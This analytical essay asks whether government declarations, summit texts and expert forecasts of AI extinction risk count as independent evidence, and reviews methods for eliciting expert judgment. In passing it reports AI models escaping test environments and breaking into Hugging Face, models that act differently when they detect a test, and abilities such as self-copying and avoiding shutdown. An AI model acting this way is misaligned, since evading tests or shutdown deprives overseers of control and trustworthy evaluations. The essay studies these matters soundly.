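Political scientists who study diffusion test whether governments choose policies independently. They ask whether conditions inside each country, such as its income or ruling party, are enough to predict when it adopts a policy, or whether they also need to know what other countries did first. As with researchers, governments responding to the same event can appear to be copying one another. Falling transport costs gave many governments a reason to open their economies in the same period, and ChatGPT reached most of them at about the same time.

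Governments are easier to study than researchers in one respect, because they publish dated speeches and texts. A reader can often trace a minister's idea to the sentence it came from.

### Whom politicians and voters follow

Copying also happens inside each country, because few politicians have time to study AI. They can instead rely on an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or expert that others use in place of their own assessment. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House of Representatives in 1969 about how they had decided on particular votes, and found that fellow members were among the strongest influences. Donald Matthews and James Stimson argued in 1975 that members who face hundreds of votes a year look to colleagues they trust, often those on the committee that handled the bill. Their computer simulation of this idea reproduced most of the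 members' actual votes.

Relying on colleagues who have studied a bill is a sensible way to divide up work, and a parliament may reach better decisions because of it. But if 300 legislators vote for an AI safety bill on the advice of five among them who studied it, outsiders learn roughly five opinions about AI, and the other 295 votes mostly show whom those legislators trust.

Voters also take cues from politicians. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people get their opinions largely from the political messages that reach them. The voters who follow politics most closely are the most likely to agree with the leaders of both parties when those leaders agree, and they move furthest apart when the leaders split. When a politician cites public worry about AI, that worry may therefore be a result of other politicians' speeches.

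Zaller's theory suggests that if Americans worry about AI because of what AI systems do, Republicans and Democrats who follow politics closely should react similarly to a new incident. If they take their views from party leaders, the two groups should drift apart once one party's leader dismisses the danger. An experiment could test this more directly by showing everyone the same warning and randomly varying which party's politician it is attributed to.

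### From one sentence to 29 signatures

The first international declaration came five months after the 2023 extinction statement. Between the two, on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted all 22 words of the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. She introduced them as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

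Six weeks later, the British prime minister quoted the same 22 words in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) and credited them to hundreds of "the world's leading AI experts". He too proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

Sunak may not have been copying von der Leyen. He had announced an AI safety summit in June, three months before her speech, and the IPCC is an obvious model for anyone who wants scientists to advise governments. The shared quotation shows a common source, so both speeches are best treated as relaying the warning of the statement's signers. Neither leader claimed otherwise, and Sunak argued that when so many of the biggest developers themselves warn of these risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously.

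Sunak deferred openly, but within limits. He told listeners that some experts think extinction will never happen, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued for acting because the outcome would be so bad if it happened. A tally that counts him as endorsing the extinction statement is correct, but it leaves out how unlikely he seemed to think extinction was.

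Some of the people he was listening to had written or signed the warnings. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, days before all three signed the statement. His government's AI taskforce had Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board. Computer Weekly reported that speakers on a Royal Society panel the day before his speech complained that the government and certain developers were stressing existential risk over harms already happening.

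The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the most capable models have a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, but doesn't mention extinction. One reason it gives is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, a point Sunak had made about the developers the week before.

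At the close of the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every nation represented had signed, including the United States and China. But diplomats normally adjust a text until everyone in the room can accept it. If the most reluctant government had objected to "catastrophic", they could have chosen a weaker word and every nation would still have signed. The wording therefore shows roughly what the most reluctant signer would tolerate. Some governments may have believed something much stronger, and others may have had no view.

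China's signature is probably the most informative of the 29. China isn't a British ally, and Sunak recalled predictions that no agreement with it would ever be possible. But signing secured Chinese officials a place in later talks, which gave them a reason to sign whether or not they thought AI was dangerous.

Fewer governments joined a more demanding statement. *Safety Testing* (2023), from the summit's second day, is about governments and developers working together on testing, and it lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. China wasn't among them. Sunak called the group "like-minded governments", so its size may depend more on who was invited than on who cared about testing.

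The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added only two signatories who hadn't already signed at Bletchley, Mexico and New Zealand. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that mentions severe risks, including from models able to evade human oversight. China took part but didn't sign. The Bletchley text and the two Seoul texts had 68 signatures in total when they came out, from only 31 parties.

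### When the governments changed

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries signed its closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

| Text | Signers | Worst outcome in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of individuals | Extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm |
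| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe" risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No catastrophe |

Twice as many governments signed the Paris statement as the Bletchley one, but this doesn't show that government concern about AI risk doubled. The Paris statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy use, and it hardly mentioned the dangers that the Bletchley signers had described.

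For the same reason, refusing to sign the statement did not mean rejecting concern about catastrophe. The British government complained that the text didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American refusal does look more like a change of mind, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

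Both governments may have meant what they signed at Bletchley, since both countries had elected new leaders by 2025. Donald Trump's refusal that year doesn't show whether Joe Biden's officials were sincere in 2023, but it is evidence against the idea that the 2023 signature reflected something the American government had found out. Trump's officials had the same intelligence agencies and could read the same files. If those files had contained overwhelming evidence of danger, ignoring it would have been much harder. The quick fading of safety language also fits Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation doesn't last, though a change of leaders explains it at least as well.

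The events of autumn 2026 are a better test of conviction because one administration made all the decisions. On 25 September, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote of risks and benefits related to "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

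SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence of any kind. Trump introduced it because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's announcement still used "artificial intelligence". A researcher who searched official documents for "superintelligence" would now see an apparent large rise in American government interest, mostly because of the change in vocabulary.

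On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The quotations come from Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

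These positions are compatible, since someone can want a hotline for accidents and still think a slowdown would be a mistake. But a hotline, a dialogue and a voluntary accord all require little of a government, so a president who thought the danger remote might agree to them as readily as one who was frightened. This fits theories of competition, which predict that governments will sign texts that commit them to nothing and resist rules that might drive investment elsewhere.

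The United States probably gave up the most that autumn when it tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November. This is weak evidence that it feared AI, since a country would do the same to a commercial or military rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended American laboratories' lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

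A careless tally could also include several other texts from November. On the 15th, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting supply chains and sensitive technology. A few days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the dialogue with China to cover how to test advanced models before their release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue would be a step from declarations towards assessments if it takes place and produces results that others can read.

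Then Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the 19th. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi proposed the two countries work together to keep AI under human control.

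Part of this dated from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi led China both then and at the time of Bletchley, so his record is the closest thing to a repeated answer from one leader. It is equally consistent with steady concern about losing control of AI and with a steady wish to be part of any talks about it.

### How separate are the official tests and reports?

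Unlike a declaration, which records what governments were willing to say, an assessment records how somebody examined a system and what they found, so other people can check it. The British institute and the *International AI Safety Report*, both of which Sunak announced in autumn 2023, are supposed to provide assessments.

The argument for the institute was that companies shouldn't be the ones to assess their own models. When its staff test whether a model can break into a computer network, they produce new evidence, which more signatures on a statement can't provide.

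However, the institute isn't fully independent of the companies. It depends on them for early access to models, and some of its staff used to work for them. Geoffrey Irving, one of the former laboratory employees whom Palisade interviewed, joined the institute as research director. Christiano went from the British taskforce's advisory board to a senior post at the institute's American counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so two governments were reporting on the same experiments.

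Shared staff matter less for a test than for an opinion. A worried evaluator can choose which dangers to look for and how gravely to describe them, but the worry doesn't change whether the model got into the network. Shared methods are a bigger problem. Suppose a company's tests and the institute's each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it 9% of the time. If half of each one's misses have a common cause, such as a model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test, both miss it about 18% of the time. The second test is still well worth having, but it then cuts the risk of a miss by only about two-fifths instead of more than two-thirds.

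Like the companies' own tests, the institute's can't show whether people would regain control of a model after something went wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing research rather than running new experiments. Much of that research came from the AI companies and from testing bodies like the British institute, which also housed the report's secretariat. Bengio chaired the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries and several international organisations.

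So the report carefully reviews evidence that was mostly already public, which is useful to someone who can't read hundreds of papers. But a reader who counts a laboratory's published test, the report's summary of that test, and a minister's speech about the report has counted one test three times. Bengio also appears at nearly every stage. He signed the extinction statement that two leaders quoted, and the governments at Bletchley endorsed him as chair of the report, which ministers can now cite.

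Bengio's role is a weaker objection to the report's contents than it seems. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but Bengio and his writers had the final say over their report, so they didn't have to weaken it to satisfy the most reluctant country. They used that freedom to describe disagreement among experts about whether people might lose control of AI, with views ranging from implausible to likely. An open letter doesn't show that range. Bengio's own concern was public long before the report, so its most useful parts may be those that are less alarming than his own statements.

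### What officials may know and can't say

A defender of counting government signatories could reply that governments have information the public doesn't. Intelligence agencies intercept communications, and companies let the British institute examine models before release. A minister who signs a vague declaration might have read an alarming file. The signature could then be the only evidence of that file outsiders ever get, just as an employee's warning may be the only sign of an unpublished test.

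Governments may have secret evidence of AI risk, but the 2023 record gives little support for this. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took what he called the highly unusual step of publishing his government's analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He summarised it as a stark warning about terrorism, weapons and crime, and placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". When he discussed extinction, he relied on a public statement by experts. He might have done so to protect secret sources, but he would also have done so if he had no secret evidence.

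The list of signers also suggests that secret evidence was not the reason governments signed. Chile and Rwanda signed the same Bletchley text as the United States and Britain, although they presumably had far less access to unreleased models. If secret evidence had been the reason, the governments that held it would probably have insisted on stronger language than those that didn't, or signed a separate text.

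A government's actions would be better evidence of what it privately knows than its signatures are, particularly actions that have real drawbacks for the government and come before any public event that could explain them. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of suddenly restricting a model when its secret tests are alarming and a 4% chance when they aren't. An unexplained restriction then has a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of alarming tests. If the government has a 95% chance of signing an international declaration when the tests are alarming and a 90% chance when they aren't, its signature has a Bayes factor of about 1.06. The American and Chinese agreement of September 2026 came after weeks of front-page news about escaped models, which could explain it without any secret evidence.

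A sceptic changing position would also be informative. If an official who had campaigned against AI regulation began to support it after a classified briefing, against the wishes of his own party, the briefing would be a likely cause. Publishing the assessment a few years later, with its original date, would settle the matter by showing outsiders what the officials knew when they signed.

Secret evidence can also be reassuring. Officials might have seen a frightening model fail every serious test for dangerous capabilities but be unable to say so without revealing how the tests work. Until some of this evidence becomes public, the possibility that governments know more than they say is a reason to be less certain, whether one thinks the risk is high or low.

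## Collecting expert judgments before they influence one another

Readers of an open letter have to guess how far the signers influenced one another. Researchers can avoid some of that guesswork by asking each expert privately, before any of them sees another's answer. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments, usually begins with such a private round. This round records what each expert thought before hearing from the group, though it can't remove the influence of what they had already read or heard.

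### Five guesses at the same number

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, each in a closed cubicle, and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. They were paid only for accuracy, not for agreeing with one another.

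After students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more alike, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

For example, suppose three people estimate a number whose true value is 100. They first guess 50, 90 and 130, then see one another's guesses and revise them to 85, 90 and 95. None of them is further from the truth than before, and two are much closer, but the average is still 90. An outsider who sees only the final answers will think the number is probably between 85 and 95. From the first answers, she could have seen how uncertain everyone was.

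The arithmetic behind this is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the estimates

In the example, the first round gives 1,167 − 1,067 = 100 and the last gives 117 − 17 = 100. The individuals improved by exactly as much as the group lost in diversity. Influence can therefore help the participants while misleading the person who asked for their opinions.

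The group's estimate did improve slightly in Zurich, perhaps because of the questions asked. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the plain average of the first guesses about murders was 838, when the true number was 198. Showing people an average like that pulls low guesses up towards the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence can improve a group's answer. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised one, where one person had far more influence than the rest, or a control group without contacts. The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks, but in the centralised ones its accuracy depended on whether the most influential person was right.

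The decentralised groups improved because people who were closer to the truth tended to revise their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and one person guesses 100 while three guess 40, for an average of 55. Each then sees the average of the other three. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the group's average stays at 55. If the accurate person moves only a tenth of the way and the others still move halfway, the group's average rises to 61.

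A later experiment with financial forecasts didn't reproduce the improvement in the group's average, though individuals again became more accurate. The mechanism also works only if stubborn people are more often right. That may be true when people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, but nobody has shown it's true when they forecast human extinction.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that neither equal nor unequal influence within a network is always better. Equal influence worked better when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle. Unequal influence worked better when a few estimates were extremely high, because those errors distort an equal-weighted average and whoever dominates the group is unlikely to have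 made one of them.

Estimates of AI risk are often lopsided in this way. If nine people put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%, the average is 5.1%, the median is 0.1%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 0.2%. There is no agreement on which of these best represents the group, but an analyst who has everyone's first answers can at least calculate all three.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

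The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons but without names, and the experts may revise their own. After two or more rounds the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers.

In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody ever found out whether the narrower range was right.

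Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without either knowing. It also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback, either statistics or arguments, made people more accurate than no feedback did. But participants can still drift towards the median just because it is the median, and the facilitator decides which reasons they read.

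Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues in Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first investigate the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see the group's answers and discuss why they differ, with a facilitator who encourages quieter members to speak. They don't have to reach a consensus; each expert privately estimates again, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

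The discussion in IDEA is meant mainly to expose misunderstandings. If one expert thinks "catastrophe" includes a stock market crash and another thinks it means extinction, averaging their numbers is pointless, and a written summary might never reveal the problem. But some people talk more than others, and *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that this makes informal discussion work like a centralised network. IDEA's facilitator can reduce the imbalance, and the private second round lets people ignore a persuasive colleague without saying so.

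Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, instead tested the experts. In his method, each expert answers a set of questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The true answer should fall between the lowest and highest values about 18 times in 20. If it does so only 10 times, the expert is badly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were accurate would do that poorly on fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 20 questions.

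Experts also score better for narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a range as wide as zero to a billion. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose ranges are too unreliable. The result is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the question that matters.

| Method | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
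|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Deference to famous names, fear of standing out | Drift towards the median, selective summaries |
| IDEA | Different readings of the question, pressure to agree | Talkative people swaying the discussion |
| Cooke's method | Giving overconfident experts as much weight as reliable ones | Test questions that differ from the real one |

For AI, test questions could cover next year's benchmark scores or how often new models will escape their test environments. As with any record on nearer-term questions, a good score would be weaker evidence of skill at judging extinction risk.

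Private answers also remain dependent if the experts read the same things beforehand. If fifty people have all studied one forecasting report, their answers may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. Cooke's method doesn't fix this, since two experts who learned from the same reliable source can both score well and then both be wrong when that source is wrong. But the method averages the experts' judgments instead of multiplying their evidence, so it won't turn fifty similar opinions into near certainty.

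### Asking people what others will say

Some statisticians try to correct for shared information by also asking each person to predict how others will answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also know that many others will get it wrong.

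Suppose everyone agrees that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% would say yes if it weren't. Starting from even odds, someone whose information points to yes gives Philadelphia a 60% chance of being the capital, and so predicts that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Someone whose information points to no gives it a 20% chance, and so predicts 66%.

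| | People who say yes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| Philadelphia isn't the capital | 60% | 73% | No |

A majority says yes in both cases, so a vote can't distinguish between them. But the predictions give weight to both possibilities, so the actual share of yes answers is higher than predicted in one case and lower in the other. Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

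Asa Palley and Jack Soll use a similar second question for numerical estimates. In their method, which they call pivoting, each person estimates a quantity and predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The analyst then moves the group's average away from the average prediction.

Suppose a well-known report says AI will automate AI research in 20 years. Each expert also has private evidence, which on average points to 10 years. They give the report and their private evidence equal weight, so their estimates average 15. Nobody can see the others' private evidence, but each expects it to point roughly to his or her own estimate. Their predictions of the others' answers therefore average 17.5, halfway between 20 and 15.

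The estimates are 2.5 years below the predictions, which suggests that the private evidence points to a lower number than the report does. The simplest version of pivoting lowers the average by the same amount, from 15 to 12.5. An analyst who knew that the experts had given their private evidence half the weight would divide 2.5 by 0.5, lower the average by 5, and recover the 10 years exactly. Ordinary averaging would count the report once for every expert who read it.

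Organisers can apply either method without learning the right answer, which makes both attractive for questions about extinction. But they can't check whether the methods' assumptions hold for those questions. Pivoting assumes that the private evidence is right on average. If the experts' private evidence comes mostly from worried friends, or mostly from colleagues who find the subject silly, pivoting makes the estimate worse by giving that evidence more weight.

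The surprisingly popular method assumes that people agree on how opinions would divide if the claim were true and if it were false. Most people can imagine how many of their neighbours would get a state capital wrong. It is much harder to say how many AI researchers would be worried if the risk were real, and a researcher in a safety team will probably guess differently from one who designs chips.

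Concern might also turn out to be surprisingly popular because researchers had been hiding their worries from one another, so that everyone underestimated how many colleagues were worried. The method would then pick "yes" because people had kept quiet, whether or not they had good grounds for worry. It would favour doubt if doubters had been the ones hiding their views. A survey that asked both questions would still be worth running, because organisers could check the predictions as soon as the answers were in. They would learn how well researchers know their own field's opinion, even if they learned little about extinction.

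### The tournament and the people who wouldn't budge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's work. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

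Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think this was the best-run exercise of its kind, although they reject its numbers as a guide to policy. They report the following estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
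| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of argument, the typical AI expert still put the risk about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster. This gap is good evidence that the two groups weren't copying each other, but both are well qualified, and readers still have to choose which to believe. People who cite the tournament sometimes make that choice without saying so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, gives the forecasters' estimate as roughly 3% and leaves out the superforecasters' figure.

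In 2025 the institute compared some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts with results. The forecasts covered AI performance on three standard tests and whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

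Both groups had therefore badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but less than four separate wins would, because all four results came from language models improving faster than expected. Across all the questions that had resolved, including those outside AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks in spring 2023. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the worried participants spent a median of 31.

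The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe here included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

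Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said it was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. These three saw growing alarm as a reason to think people might prevent the catastrophe, which makes it harder to treat public concern as a sign of danger.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would have changed their minds by then. Rosenberg and colleagues think this question was informative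 mostly because participants would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they can't rule out simple deference.

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A list of p(doom) figures for this century would make the sceptics look far less worried about AI than they were.

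The organisers chose two groups that disagreed with each other, and the worried participants came through referrals from effective altruists and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. So the study can't show how common either view is. But the sceptics did say in advance that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, and the incidents of summer 2026 are much closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would be an inexpensive way to test whether their views have changed.

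### A standing panel and a Delphi study

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys the same several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with a group of superforecasters. It could therefore supply the repeated answers from the same people that the AI Impacts surveys lack. However, most of its questions are about AI's progress and its effects on society rather than extinction.

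In the spring of 2026, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that beats nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Similar groups were far apart on extinction risk in 2022, so the two groups' closeness on timing is little evidence of whether they agree on the danger.

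*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, gave reasons, read one another's anonymous responses and could revise their ratings. They judged dangerous AI capabilities the most likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

That interval describes how much the average might differ with another panel of similar experts. It doesn't mean the true risk is 95% likely to lie inside it, because a mistake that most of the panel shared would shift the whole interval. According to the study, its figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and small changes to its definitions could push some risks over or under 10%.

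The panel's estimates also look strange when combined. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the panel's actual estimate of that chance could be much lower. But experts who rate 24 risks one at a time may not notice what their answers jointly imply, even after three rounds of feedback on each risk. The researchers could have checked for this by also asking for the chance of any catastrophe.

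### Is there any knowledge to pool?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no procedure can make these estimates reliable because the forecasters have no special knowledge to combine. They repeated the objection in September 2026, when p(doom) figures were widely reported.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the reasons tournament forecasters gave, they found the same speculation anyone might offer. Averaging the forecasts won't help if most forecasters share the same biases,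 and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried people are more likely to take up both AI safety and forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that choosing forecasters by their track records can't screen out those who exaggerate very small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

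That number is so large partly because of how they set up the example. The two people forecast different events, and only one event in a hundred is improbable enough for the difference to matter. A test with only improbable events would work much faster. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So if a forecaster gave each of them 1% and none happened, that would be evidence that the figures were too high. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in general. But I think the objection holds for extinction, because nothing on the test would be much like it, so passing wouldn't show that a person could judge that risk too.

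(The tournament tried to get round the long wait by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians now give everyone an obvious number to aim at, so in a repeat the answers might agree for that reason alone.)

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies on behalf of the forecasters. She is defending her own field, having worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that people make forecasts anyway and that using words like "negligible" only hides them, though she doesn't claim that anyone knows the exact risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI development would increase the risk is also a forecast.

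In her best example, two people react to the same hypothetical news. One puts AI risk at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given the attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it 80%, moves only to 10.2%. Their forecasts show that the attack surprised the sceptic, and the two could have agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

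The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. If he gives the attack a 1% chance and would then put the risk at one in a thousand, he must already think the risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times what he said. But this somewhat helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

She also describes how Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while articles in Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera predicted that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were impressive, but they don't answer the objection, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where there are past wars to draw on.

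Their objection is strongest against the single figure for extinction by 2100. I would not put much weight on the difference between 0.38% and 3%, except as a sign that two careful groups disagree. The objection is weaker against questions about the near future, such as whether a model will escape its test environment next year, because these have precedents and people will soon see the answers. Staff at AI companies may also have evidence on such questions that the forecasters of 2022 lacked. A good way to collect it would be to ask them privately, company by company, before anyone circulates a letter.
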